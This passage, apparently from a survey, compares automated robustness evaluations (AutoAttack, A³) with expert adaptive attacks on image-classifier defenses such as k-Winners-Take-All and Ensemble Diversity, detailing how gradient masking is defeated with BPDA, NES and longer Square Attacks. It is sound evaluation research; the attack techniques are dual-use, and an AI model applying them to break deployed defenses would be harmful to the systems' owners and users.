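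They then ran Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_0$ attack on the combined function without further changes. This attack uses gradient descent, here with up to 500 iterations, to find a misclassified image, then freezes some pixels at their original values and tries again with the rest. They accepted any wrong label, which was ten times faster than trying each wrong class in turn but needed somewhat larger changes. The median adversarial example changed 14.8 pixels. Carlini and Wagner reported 15 for an undefended model, a difference within the margin of error, so the defense added no measurable robustness.

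The expert only had to notice that the original test had left the compression out of the attack, not come up with a new idea. A tool that always attacks the complete implementation would include the compression.

### The claim that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated"

From the thirteen cases, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no tool, however sophisticated, will ever evaluate defenses comprehensively. They supported this with an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. The rule clearly applies to a fixed attack such as AutoAttack. It applies less clearly to a program that examines a defense and then chooses its attack. The first program of this form, A³, appeared a year later.

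No single strategy sufficed for all thirteen defenses, partly because Tramèr and colleagues had looked for defenses based on different ideas. This doesn't rule out a program that chooses among strategies. Tramèr and colleagues stress that every attack used known techniques, which suggests that much of the work was selecting and combining them.

When Tramèr and colleagues submitted the paper to NeurIPS, two of the three reviewers questioned whether the defenses needed hand-crafted attacks. One asked whether the failures could be turned into a few automated strategies, and why black-box attacks would not break all the defenses. The other noted that PGD with better settings broke many of the defenses, reasoned that AutoAttack should break those too, and asked how many of the thirteen really needed a careful adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues replied with three arguments, which largely satisfied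 both reviewers. But A³ did not exist yet, and the arguments are not equally strong against it.

**AutoAttack was weaker than the experts' attacks on some defenses.** AutoAttack left 19% accuracy on k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, while the hand-made attack left 0%. It also did worse than the experts on ME-Net and, in tests for which the reply gave no figures, on Asymmetrical Adversarial Training and Generative Classifiers. The two k-Winners-Take-All results are only loosely comparable because the attacks faced different networks. Part of the gap also came from using fewer queries and restarts. When Croce and Hein reran Square Attack on their network with twice the queries and ten restarts, accuracy under this one attack fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, though they measured the lower figure on only 500 images.

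A³ has narrowed this gap, but the argument still holds against it on two defenses, where small differences remain. On the adversarially trained version of k-Winners-Take-All, the defense in the test without NES, A³ came within about 2 points of the expert. On Turning a Weakness into a Strength, a detector defense, Yao and colleagues measured 6.25% with AutoAttack and 3.07% with A³. The expert had reached 0%, though possibly under easier conditions.

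**AutoAttack does not apply to many defenses.** Croce and Hein built it for image classifiers without a detector, and in 2020 they tested it only on $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets. Five of the thirteen defenses can reject an input as suspicious, and the main difficulty in attacking them is finding a suitable loss. One of these five, Temporal Dependency, protects speech recognition. Robust Sparse Fourier Transform deals with sparse changes to an image.

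Yao and colleagues ran both tools on detector defenses. But neither tool accounts for the detector while changing an image, so the difficulty described in the reply remains.

The point about speech and sparse changes differs because it concerns what the tools' designers had built so far, and someone can extend a tool to a new type of input or a new norm. *OASIS* has since extended component search to text classifiers. One existing attack on the complete defense was enough to break Robust Sparse Fourier Transform, so a tool that included this attack would probably have succeeded.

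The reply described how to defeat AutoAttack with a masking layer. If Square Attack and FAB already fail on a model, adding a layer that hides its gradients, for example by rounding, makes PGD fail too. The model then appears highly robust under AutoAttack, although an expert could easily get around the layer.

Yao and colleagues ran an experiment very close to this one, apparently without intending it as a test of the argument. They took JEM, a classifier that also models how likely an image is, and added JPEG compression before the network and a "reverse sigmoid" layer that distorts gradients at its output. JEM suits this kind of experiment well because, on one version of it, Croce and Hein had found that Square Attack alone left its accuracy at 73.12% and FAB alone at 66.48%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 6.36%.

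In Yao and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack reduced plain JEM's accuracy to 5.15%, but only to 15.27% after they added the two obstacle layers. A³ removed both layers from its surrogate and reduced accuracy to 5.24%, almost the same as for the plain model. Yao and colleagues also added the layers to an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.04% to 60.72%, and A³ brought it back to 60.04%.

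AutoAttack did this well only because Yao and colleagues gave it BPDA for the JPEG step. Without BPDA, all its gradient-based attacks would have failed, leaving only Square Attack, which does badly on JEM. The recipe therefore works against plain AutoAttack, but with these two layers it failed against A³. A defender who knows how A³ works could still look for a layer that A³ can't remove and that its three stand-ins imitate poorly. The no-free-lunch rule would then apply to A³ too, until someone extended its search space. An expert has the same problem with an unfamiliar defense but can respond to it directly.

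The reply didn't answer the reviewer's question with a number, but its arguments imply one. AutoAttack fell short on four of the thirteen defenses, and four more were outside its scope, for a total of eight. On two of the other five, Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy and Ensemble Diversity, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero for the versions without adversarial training. The last three are Error Correcting Codes, EMPIR and Mixup Inference. Tramèr and colleagues broke Error Correcting Codes by removing output layers, switching to a hinge loss, targeting each wrong class and restarting PGD, all of which A³ can do.

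The figure of eight out of thirteen doesn't show how often defenses in general need an expert. Tramèr and colleagues left out defenses based only on adversarial training, because these don't change how the model computes its answer and usually need no adaptive attack. Most of the defenses that Croce and Hein tested were of this kind. Each group's choice of defenses therefore favored its own view of automation.

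### Which of the thirteen have automated results

Croce and Hein tested four of the thirteen defenses with AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues tested three with both AutoAttack and A³, including two of those four. Together, they report figures for five defenses. The reply to the reviewers gives a verdict on two more, but no figures.

| Defense | What it does | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest activations in each layer | Figure | Figure |
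| Ensemble Diversity | Trains several networks to differ in how they score wrong classes | Figure | Figure |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Rejects inputs that react unusually to noise or to an attack | Figure | Figure |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | Trains the network to map each class close to a fixed point | Figure | None |
| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | Figure | None |
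| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Trains one robust detector for each class | Verdict only | None |
| Generative Classifiers | Scores each class by how well a generative model explains the image | Verdict only | None |
| The Odds Are Odd | Rejects inputs whose class scores shift under noise | None | None |
| Robust Sparse Fourier Transform | Compresses the image before classifying it | None | None |
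| Error Correcting Codes | Combines networks that each solve a different two-way task | None | None |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks of different numerical precision | None | None |
| Temporal Dependency | Compares the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole | None | None |
| Mixup Inference | Blends the input with random other images and averages the results | None | None |

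It is unclear whether anyone has since run an automated attack on the last six. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a tool that builds an ensemble from AutoAttack's components, but the tool was tested on the RobustBench leaderboard. The leaderboard excludes randomized models such as Mixup Inference, and it covers only $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ changes to images, which rules out the speech and sparse-change defenses. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues had language-model agents attack published defenses and reported success on 13% to 21% of them, but a success rate over many defenses can't replace a robust accuracy for one of these six.

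### What must match before two figures can be compared

Even when a defense has figures for both automated and hand-crafted attacks, they may come from different experiments. The figures are comparable only if the trained network, budget, test images and metric all match.

Two networks trained with the same defense can differ in robustness, so ideally the attacks being compared use the same checkpoint, the file of trained weights that researchers usually release. For k-Winners-Take-All, Croce and Hein attacked a DenseNet121, but Tramèr and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18, which has a different architecture. Yao and colleagues may not have tested the published version of Ensemble Diversity. They list JPEG compression, a reverse sigmoid and random rotation among the layers that A³ removed from it, but the original defense changes only how the networks are trained.

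**The budget.** Every change that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one. If $A(\varepsilon)$ is a network's true robust accuracy, then

$$A(\varepsilon_2) \le A(\varepsilon_1) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \varepsilon_1 \le \varepsilon_2 .$$

A bound found at a small budget therefore also holds at a larger one, but not the other way around. On Ensemble Diversity, for example, the expert and AutoAttack both reached 0%, but the expert solved the harder problem, using a budget of 0.01 where AutoAttack used 0.02. These papers also use both 0.031 and 8/255, but the difference is only about a tenth of one brightness step and hardly matters.

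**The test images.** Croce and Hein used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for most defenses but only 1,000 for ME-Net, which is slow. They measured 18.2% on one ME-Net model. The standard error of such a figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.182 \times 0.818}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 points. If another attack runs on a different 1,000 images, a gap of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance. For randomized defenses the number of repetitions matters too. Croce and Hein classified each adversarial image five times and averaged the results, and Yao and colleagues did so ten times.

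Tramèr and colleagues chose a metric to suit each defense. They used robust accuracy, a detector's catch rate, or the median size of a successful change. The median size can't be converted into robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget without the results for each image.

Detectors complicate even robust accuracy, because a rejected image is neither correctly classified nor misclassified. Yao and colleagues count only images that the detector accepts in their original or attacked form. Suppose the detector accepts at least one form of 80 images out of 100, and the model misclassifies an accepted form of 20 of them. Robust accuracy is then 1 − 20/80 = 75%. Dividing by all 100 images would give 80% for the same attack.

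Yao and colleagues' paper can also mislead readers in two ways. They added BPDA to AutoAttack, so its column shows a stronger baseline than the plain tool, which makes A³'s advantage look smaller. They also say A³ produces "3.0%-50.8% additional adversarial examples", but these figures are percentage-point differences in robust accuracy. On one k-Winners-Take-All model, for example, robust accuracy fell from 64.91% to 17.70%, a difference of 47.2 points, while the share of misclassified images more than doubled, from 35.09% to 82.30%.

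The five defenses with figures meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Defense | Expert attack | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 0.031 | 8/255 (Croce and Hein) |
| ME-Net | 8/255, models from the designers | 8/255, models from the designers, 1,000 images (Croce and Hein) |
| k-Winners-Take-All | ResNet-18, 8/255 | DenseNet121, 0.031 (Croce and Hein); 4/255 and 8/255 (Yao and colleagues) |
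| Ensemble Diversity | 0.01 | 0.02 (Croce and Hein); 4/255, probably with extra layers (Yao and colleagues) |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Budgets of the original paper, accuracy and detection rate | 8/255, accuracy on accepted images (Yao and colleagues) |

The closest comparisons are for Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, ME-Net, and the adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All model at 8/255. For the last of these, Yao and colleagues cite the expert's result themselves. The comparison for Turning a Weakness into a Strength is the weakest. The original paper's tests included a budget of 0.1, more than three times 8/255, so the expert's 0% may partly reflect an easier task.

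## Where the two agree: adversarially trained models and changed training losses

Some defenses change only how a network is trained. Adversarial training is the main example, and a new training loss is another. The attacker still faces an ordinary network. Gradients pass through every layer, the same image always gets the same answer, and there is no detector or preprocessing step. An expert has little to work around, so a good standard attack should do about as well as a hand-crafted one.

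### Adversarially trained networks

Yao and colleagues ran AutoAttack and A³ on five networks from RobustBench, each trained with a different refinement of adversarial training. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255 or very close to it.

| Refinement | AutoAttack | A³ | Speed of A³'s attack relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive tuning of settings | 62.80% | 62.79% | 3.6× |
| Perturbing the weights during training | 60.04% | 60.01% | 2.8× |
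| Giving some training images more weight | 59.64% | 59.56% | 2.3× |
| Extra unlabeled images | 59.53% | 59.51% | 2.3× |
| Compressing the network | 57.14% | 57.16% | 1.6× |

The largest difference, 0.08 points, amounts to eight of the 10,000 test images. The standard deviation between repeated runs of A³ was below 0.2 points, so differences this small may be due to chance. Including the search, A³ took longer than AutoAttack on all five networks. On a sixth network, trained with a variant of adversarial training called feature scattering, A³ was slightly weaker than AutoAttack, leaving 37.11% accuracy compared with 36.74%.

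On the five networks in the table, every attack that A³ found was a variation of APGD, which AutoAttack already uses, so the two tools' results are not independent evidence. The chained attacks of Mao and colleagues gained slightly more on such networks, up to about 2 points.

Tramèr and colleagues left plain adversarial training out of their study, so the hand-run attacks on these networks come mostly from the people who trained them. One group ran PGD on each image for 200 steps from each of 180 starting points and measured 52.81% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein got 52.84% on the same network with AutoAttack's standard settings. This network was the only one of their 49 deterministic models on which AutoAttack did not go below the designers' own figure.

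RobustBench lists eleven more networks whose designers added MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class separately, to AutoAttack. This lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 points. One of them is the first network in the table above, for which the designers measured 62.76% robust accuracy. The results from AutoAttack, A³ and the designers for that network therefore differ by at most four images in 10,000.

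All of these attacks might be missing the same images, and only a proven lower bound can rule that out. Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST digit network whose robust accuracy is proven to be at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so no expert could lower that figure by more than 0.64 points. The network classifies 98.38% of unaltered digits correctly, which makes it a more useful example than the much less accurate certified CIFAR-10 network. But its designers trained it specifically to make such proofs possible, and the gap could be wider on other networks.

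### Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy

The designers of this defense replaced the cross-entropy loss during training. They gave each class $i$ a fixed center $\mu_i$ and trained a network $g$ to map every image close to the center of its class. Let

$$d_i(x) = \|g(x) - \mu_i\|_2$$

be the distance from an image's features to center $i$. Training minimizes $d_y$ for the correct class $y$, and the finished model picks the class with the smallest distance. To get ordinary class scores, the designers used the negative distances as logits, $z_i = -d_i$. They then tested the model with standard attacks such as PGD on cross-entropy.

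Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. A wrong class then gets a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, far below the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can represent. The gradient of the cross-entropy therefore rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow, even though the network is differentiable.

Tramèr and colleagues first divided the logits by a large constant, which had broken an earlier defense. Accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They found it worrying that a change of scale helped at all, and concluded that the attack needed a loss suited to the defense. They replaced the cross-entropy with $\|g(x) - \mu_t\|_2^2$, which they minimized for each wrong class $t$ in turn. This reduced accuracy to under 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

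AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 0.00% at 8/255, practically the same budget. Its cross-entropy attack alone reduced accuracy to 89.48%, barely below the 93.52% the model scored on unaltered images. Square Attack reduced it to 35.82%, and FAB and the targeted DLR attack each reduced it to 0.00%.

The DLR loss succeeded because its numerator contains nearly the same quantity that the experts had chosen. For a target class $t$,

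$$z_t - z_y = d_y - d_t ,$$

so raising the loss moves the image's features toward the center of class $t$ and away from the correct one. AutoAttack doesn't need to know that the centers exist, because the model already reports the distances as logits. The denominator of the loss takes care of the scale. It may also explain why dividing by a constant helped so little: one constant has to suit every image, while DLR rescales each image by the gaps between its own logits.

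Tramèr and colleagues had left readers an exercise: test whether PGD with a plain margin between logits could push the accuracy toward 0%. Croce and Hein nearly answered this with the untargeted DLR loss, which divides such a margin by a denominator and reduced accuracy to 0.49%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the loss, and targeting each class removed the last half point.

The designers also combined their loss with adversarial training and reported 55.0% accuracy under attack for that version. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 57.07%, and the full ensemble reduced it to 43.48%, about the same as for Mądry and colleagues' original method. Tramèr and colleagues gave no separate figure for this version.

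### Ensemble Diversity

This defense trains several networks together and combines their predictions. Its training loss is

$$\sum_m L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_m(x), y) \;-\; \alpha\, H(f(x)) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{Vol}^2 ,$$

where $f_m$ is one network, $f$ is the ensemble and $H$ is the entropy of the ensemble's prediction, which grows as the probabilities become more even. To compute $\mathrm{Vol}$, the designers took each network's probabilities without the leading class, scaled them to unit length, and measured the volume that these vectors span. The volume is zero if two networks divide their probability among the remaining classes in the same proportions. Training therefore rewards networks that disagree about the wrong answers, which should make the ensemble harder to fool with one small change.

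Nothing in this loss hides gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues expected ordinary attacks to work and looked for signs that the designers had stopped their attacks too early. One sign was that the ensemble had scored 30.4% at a budget of 0.02, better than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model. The other was that PGD had done worse from a random starting point than from the original image, although random starts often help.

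The designers had used ten steps of ε/10 each, which can move a pixel value by at most ε in total. An attack that starts from the original value therefore reaches the edge of the budget only if it never changes direction. If it starts at a random point on one side of the original value, it can't reach the edge on the other side at all, which would account for the second oddity.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released ensemble at a budget of 0.01 and made one change after another:

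| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Boundary attack added | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps did not improve the attack further. The boundary attack starts from an image that the model clearly misclassifies, in this case one made with a perturbation budget of 0.15, and moves toward the original image along the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications.

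These adjustments required no new loss or insight into the volume term. APGD makes the most important of them automatically, since it begins with steps of 2ε, twenty times the size of the designers' steps, and shortens them when progress stalls. When Croce and Hein attacked the ensemble at ε = 0.02, one run of 100 APGD steps with ordinary cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 0.18%, and the full AutoAttack reduced it to 0.00%. The designers had reported 34.0% accuracy for a version with added adversarial training, which AutoAttack reduced to 1.02%.

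AutoAttack had twice the expert's perturbation budget, though, and nobody seems to have published its result at the expert's budget of 0.01. The closest figures come from Yao and colleagues, who used a budget of 4/255 (about 0.016), probably on a version with extra layers. AutoAttack left 4.14% accuracy and A³ left 3.94%. AutoAttack clearly shows that the defense is weak, but we don't know whether it would find every adversarial example at 0.01.

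### How far the four attacks disagree

Cross-entropy was almost sufficient on Ensemble Diversity and nearly useless on Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, although both defenses change only the training. Croce and Hein's results for the separate members of AutoAttack show how common such reversals are:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
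| Extra unlabeled images | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Ensemble Diversity (ε = 0.02) | 0.18% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 88.55% | 0.00% |
| Certified MNIST network (ε = 0.3) | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% |

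Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation are variants of adversarial training that generate their training images differently. Both are about 23 points less robust than the network with extra unlabeled images, but an evaluator who used only cross-entropy would rank them above it. Their designers appear to have done this, because they reported 60.6% and 68.7%, close to the cross-entropy column. The automated tool found much stronger attacks than they did. Yao and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness here because using cross-entropy during adversarial training can make a model resistant to attacks with that loss but not to others.

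The targeted DLR attack is not a sufficient default by itself. It comes within 1.1 points of the full ensemble on every row, but on k-Winners-Take-All it left accuracy 12 points higher than Square Attack did. Square Attack fails even more badly on Ensemble Diversity, by 88.5 points. (The 70-point gap that Croce and Hein give as its worst covers only their main set of models.) An evaluator can't tell in advance which attack in the ensemble will fail on a new defense, but the ensemble's figure is reliable as long as one of them works.

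### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026 Bartoldson and colleagues' network led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with 73.71% robust accuracy, and the site listed no lower result for it. Of the 98 defended networks on the leaderboard, 16 had a known robust accuracy lower than AutoAttack had measured. For eleven of these, the designers had used the MultiTargeted attack, and the difference was at most 0.13 points. The other five change how the model computes its answer, and their differences ranged from 0.37 to 11.1 points.

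On the harder CIFAR-100, MALT, an outside attack from 2024, lowered the leading model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66% and another adversarially trained network's from 38.83% to 38.77%, according to RobustBench. These small reductions are good evidence that AutoAttack's estimates are accurate for such networks, but not proof. RobustBench invites outside adaptive attacks especially where AutoAttack's warnings suggest an overestimate, so ordinary adversarially trained networks may attract less effort.

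Larger corrections occurred when someone took an adversarially trained network and added a component to it:

| Added component | Dataset | Network without it | AutoAttack with it | Lowest known result with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

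*MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operator that suppresses small variations of a network's internal features around their mean. This should block small adversarial changes, but it also flattens the function an attacker needs to differentiate. APGD with BPDA overcame this flattening in all three cases. The successful attack on the neural ODE block, which passes features through a differential equation, made adversarial images on the original network and transferred them to the modified one.

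In every row, accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack but fell below that of the unmodified network under the adapted attack. Both repairs are simple, and A³ might have found the first on its own because its search space includes BPDA. AutoAttack could not have, and its figures are still in use. In July 2026 *VanillaBench* still listed the first MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%.

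## Defenses that hide their gradients

MeanSparse blocks gradients as a side effect of suppressing small variations in a network's features, whereas Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) blocked them deliberately in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They noted that accurate networks always seem to have adversarial examples, and proposed making those examples hard to find instead of removing them. Tramèr and colleagues included this defense among the thirteen they evaluated because its success would have contradicted Athalye and colleagues' argument that masking gradients is a fundamental flaw.

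AutoAttack and A³ both include attacks that need no gradient, and A³ can also alter the model, so in principle both should handle defenses that hide their gradients well. Their actual performance depends a lot on how long they run.

### How k-Winners-Take-All makes the loss jagged

The defense replaces the activation function, the simple operation that each layer of a network applies to its outputs. For a layer with $N$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the new function is

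$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest outputs,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The designers set $k$ to a fixed share γ of $N$ and call γ the sparsity ratio. At γ = 0.1, a layer with 1,000 outputs keeps 100 of them.

Suppose a layer computes the values 5, 2.01, 2.00 and 1, and $k = 2$. The layer keeps the two largest values and passes on 5, 2.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 2.02, the layer passes on 5, 0, 2.02 and 0 instead. If the next layer multiplies the second value by 3 and the third by −3, their combined contribution jumps from 6.03 to −6.06. The usual activation function, ReLU, only sets negative values to zero, so it would pass on both values, and their contribution would move from 0.03 to −0.03.

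As long as every layer keeps the same winners, the network is a linear function of the image. When the winners change, it switches to a different linear function. ReLU networks also consist of linear pieces, but those pieces meet at their edges, and the pieces of a k-Winners-Take-All network do not. Xiao and colleagues proved that the pieces are small if the layers are wide. Take an image $x$ with $m$ numbers and a layer with random weights and width

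$$l \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\right).$$

With probability at least $1 - 2^{-m}$, the layer's winners change for every other image whose squared distance from $x$, measured perpendicular to $x$, is at least $\beta\|x\|^2$. A wider layer allows a smaller β, so a smaller change to the image is enough to cause a jump. (The distance has to be perpendicular because multiplying the whole image by a constant doesn't change which outputs are largest.)

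Such a network can still be trained, even though training also follows gradients, because training changes the weights rather than the image, and there are far more weights than pixels. Xiao and colleagues showed that jumps are rare in this much larger space, and they had no trouble training the networks, apart from slow progress at low sparsity ratios. The defense therefore blocks the attacker's gradients while leaving the gradients used in training mostly intact.

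The k-Winners-Take-All paper also considered BPDA, which substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. The paper identified no smooth approximation to a k-Winners-Take-All network, and argued that even if one existed for a single layer, its errors would accumulate from layer to layer. The experts who attacked the defense did not refute this. They left the search for a smooth approximation to the reader and used a different attack.

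### The expert attack

Tramèr and colleagues found several reasons to doubt the original evaluation. The designers ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and didn't repeat them from new starting points. Their only black-box test transferred adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network. The designers called this the strongest black-box attack, but Tramèr and colleagues disagreed because two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally. They estimated that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

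The experts tested two ResNet-18 networks at γ = 0.1, for which the designers had reported 13.1% robust accuracy with standard training and 50.0% with adversarial training. They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the gap between class scores along a random direction from an image. The gap stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, stayed constant again and jumped back, within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient was correct on each plateau but gave no information about the jumps at its edges.

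A staircase shows what is missing. Its slope is zero on every step, so the average of many slopes is also zero. But someone who compares the height at two points a few steps apart can tell at once which way is up. The corresponding estimate for a loss $L$ is

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_j) - L(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j ,$$

where each $u_j$ is a random direction drawn from a normal distribution and σ sets how far apart the two points are. NES, one of the attacks in A³'s pool, works this way. It needs only the model's scores.

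Each step of the final attack used 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, with σ set to the full budget of 8/255. After 100 steps, the network with standard training had 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 0.16%.

It isn't entirely clear which estimate produced these figures. Tramèr and colleagues had planned to use differences in the loss, but the formula they printed averages gradients over the perturbed copies, which would miss the jumps. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of query-based and transfer attacks on recent defenses, follows the printed formula. It describes the attack as longer PGD with averaging and treats a query-based attack as something the experts only suggested. Yao and colleagues instead credit the 0.16% to NES. They are probably right, because the printed formula divides by σ, which makes sense for differences in the loss but not for an average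 of gradients.

Adding k-Winners-Take-All to adversarial training seems to have destroyed nearly all of its benefit, since Mądry and colleagues' method with an ordinary activation function keeps about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is probably because adversarial training needs an attack that works. If PGD finds adversarial examples only by luck, the network trains mostly on images that were never very hard to classify.

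### AutoAttack relies on one of its four attacks

Croce and Hein attacked a different network, a DenseNet121 that the designers had released, at a budget of 0.031. The network classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly, and the designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FAB | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
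| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four | 18.50% |

FAB did not fool the network on any image the network had classified correctly. Square Attack did best because it compares the loss before and after a large change to the image and uses no gradients. Adding the other three attacks lowered the network's accuracy by less than 2 points below its accuracy under Square Attack alone.

The gradient attacks still succeeded on many images, but apparently by luck, as the experts had suspected of their own PGD run. When Croce and Hein ran APGD with cross-entropy from five starting points instead of one, accuracy under attack fell from 39.99% to 32.38%. On the network adversarially trained with extra unlabeled images, the same change lowered it only from 61.74% to 61.47%. The best step size for plain PGD also suggests luck. On the DenseNet121, PGD did best with steps of 2ε with each of three losses, although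 steps this large are too coarse for most networks. Croce and Hein compare PGD with such steps to an informed random search.

AutoAttack exposed the defense's weakness by measuring a robust accuracy 33.9 points below the designers' own figure, but a longer Square Attack lowered it much further, to 8.0%. The longer attack used ten restarts and allowed up to 100,000 queries per image, compared with AutoAttack's 5,000. The 8.0% figure comes from 500 images and has a standard error of about 1.2 points, far too small to explain the difference between the two attacks' results.

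### What A³ gained, and what it gained it from

Yao and colleagues tested three k-Winners-Take-All models:

| Training and budget | AutoAttack | A³ | A³ under other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% | |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | 17.70% with 30 seconds per image |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% (NES removed) | |

On the model with standard training, A³ needed no black-box attack. All three attacks it chose were versions of APGD, the first with the L1 loss on class probabilities. Yao and colleagues attribute the result to the better choice of loss. In a separate test, PGD with a public library's default settings left 25.4% accuracy, while PGD with tuned settings left 14.7%, already below AutoAttack's result. Searching through ordinary gradient attacks can work surprisingly well on a loss surface this jagged. The search didn't reach the expert's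 0%, but the expert had twice the perturbation budget and probably attacked a different network.

The adversarially trained model at 4/255 is the clearest case of a tool that had the right attack but too little time to run it. With a limit of 1 second per image, A³ chose three versions of APGD and improved on AutoAttack by 1.35 points, which is within the variation of about 1.5 points that Yao and colleagues saw between runs on this model. Even single-step FGSM with default settings did slightly better than the whole of AutoAttack, leaving accuracy at 64.7%. The search space included NES, but the search could use it only under the 30-second limit, where it paired NES with a hinge loss on probabilities. The attack alone then took 2,280 minutes, or about 14 seconds per image, compared with about 1 second for AutoAttack.

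The time limit therefore produces misleading agreement. A³ and AutoAttack gave nearly the same figure on this model, but both were wrong by at least 46 points. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, such close agreement would be a reason to trust the figure.

At 8/255, the search without NES returned three Square Attacks with different losses. Removing NES may have made little difference, because the time limit for this model was 3 seconds per image, and at 4/255 NES was useful only with more time than that.

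#### The baselines that do not fit together

AutoAttack's robust accuracy figures for the two adversarially trained models, 64.91% at 4/255 and 5.40% at 8/255, are hard to reconcile. They are logically possible, since a larger budget can only lower a network's true robust accuracy, but a drop of almost 60 points when the budget doubles is unusually steep. If Square Attack is the part of AutoAttack that works on this defense, it has to be nearly useless at 4/255 and nearly perfect at 8/255.

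The simplest explanation is that the two rows describe different networks. Yao and colleagues mark the models they obtained from a defense's designers, but neither of these is marked, and they give no architecture for either. Alternatively, the rows may describe a single network whose jumps let Square Attack start to succeed somewhere between the two budgets. Because the discrepancy remains unexplained, each row is useful for comparing two tools on one model, but the two rows together provide little evidence about the effect of the budget.

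#### Missing components or too little computing

The query-based attacks on this defense differ enormously in how much work they do for each image:

| Attack | Model and budget | Most queries or samples per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack in AutoAttack | DenseNet121, 0.031 | 5,000 | 20.44% |
| Longer Square Attack | DenseNet121, 0.031 | 100,000 | 8.0% |
| A³, three Square Attacks | Adversarially trained, 8/255 | 72,000 | 2.31% |
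| A³, NES | Adversarially trained, 4/255 | 320,000 | 17.70% |
| Expert | Adversarially trained ResNet-18, 8/255 | 2,000,000 | 0.16% |

The figures for A³ are the upper limits of its search space, which allows up to 8,000 queries and three repeats for each Square Attack, and 80 steps of 4,000 samples for NES. The attacks it chose may have used fewer queries. The expert used 400 times as many queries per image as AutoAttack's Square Attack, and several times more than A³ would have allowed even without a time limit. Only the first two rows share a network, so the table does not show how accuracy falls as queries increase.

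AutoAttack's budget was clearly too small on the DenseNet121, because one of its own attacks more than halved the figure when it ran for longer. A³'s budget was also too small on the adversarially trained model at 4/255. AutoAttack may have fallen short on that model because it lacks NES, but nobody seems to have tested whether a long Square Attack would have done just as well.

A missing component would matter more if the expert attack did average gradients over noisy copies of the image, because A³ can average gradients only over a model's own randomness and turns that off for deterministic models such as these. In that case, A³ could have matched the expert only with a different method, such as NES or Square Attack. Either way, k-Winners-Take-All is weak evidence that automation lacks the expert's ideas. The expert recognized that the gradient was useless and was then willing to run a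 slow attack, a choice that a tool with a fixed time limit can't make.

### Repairing the model instead of the attack

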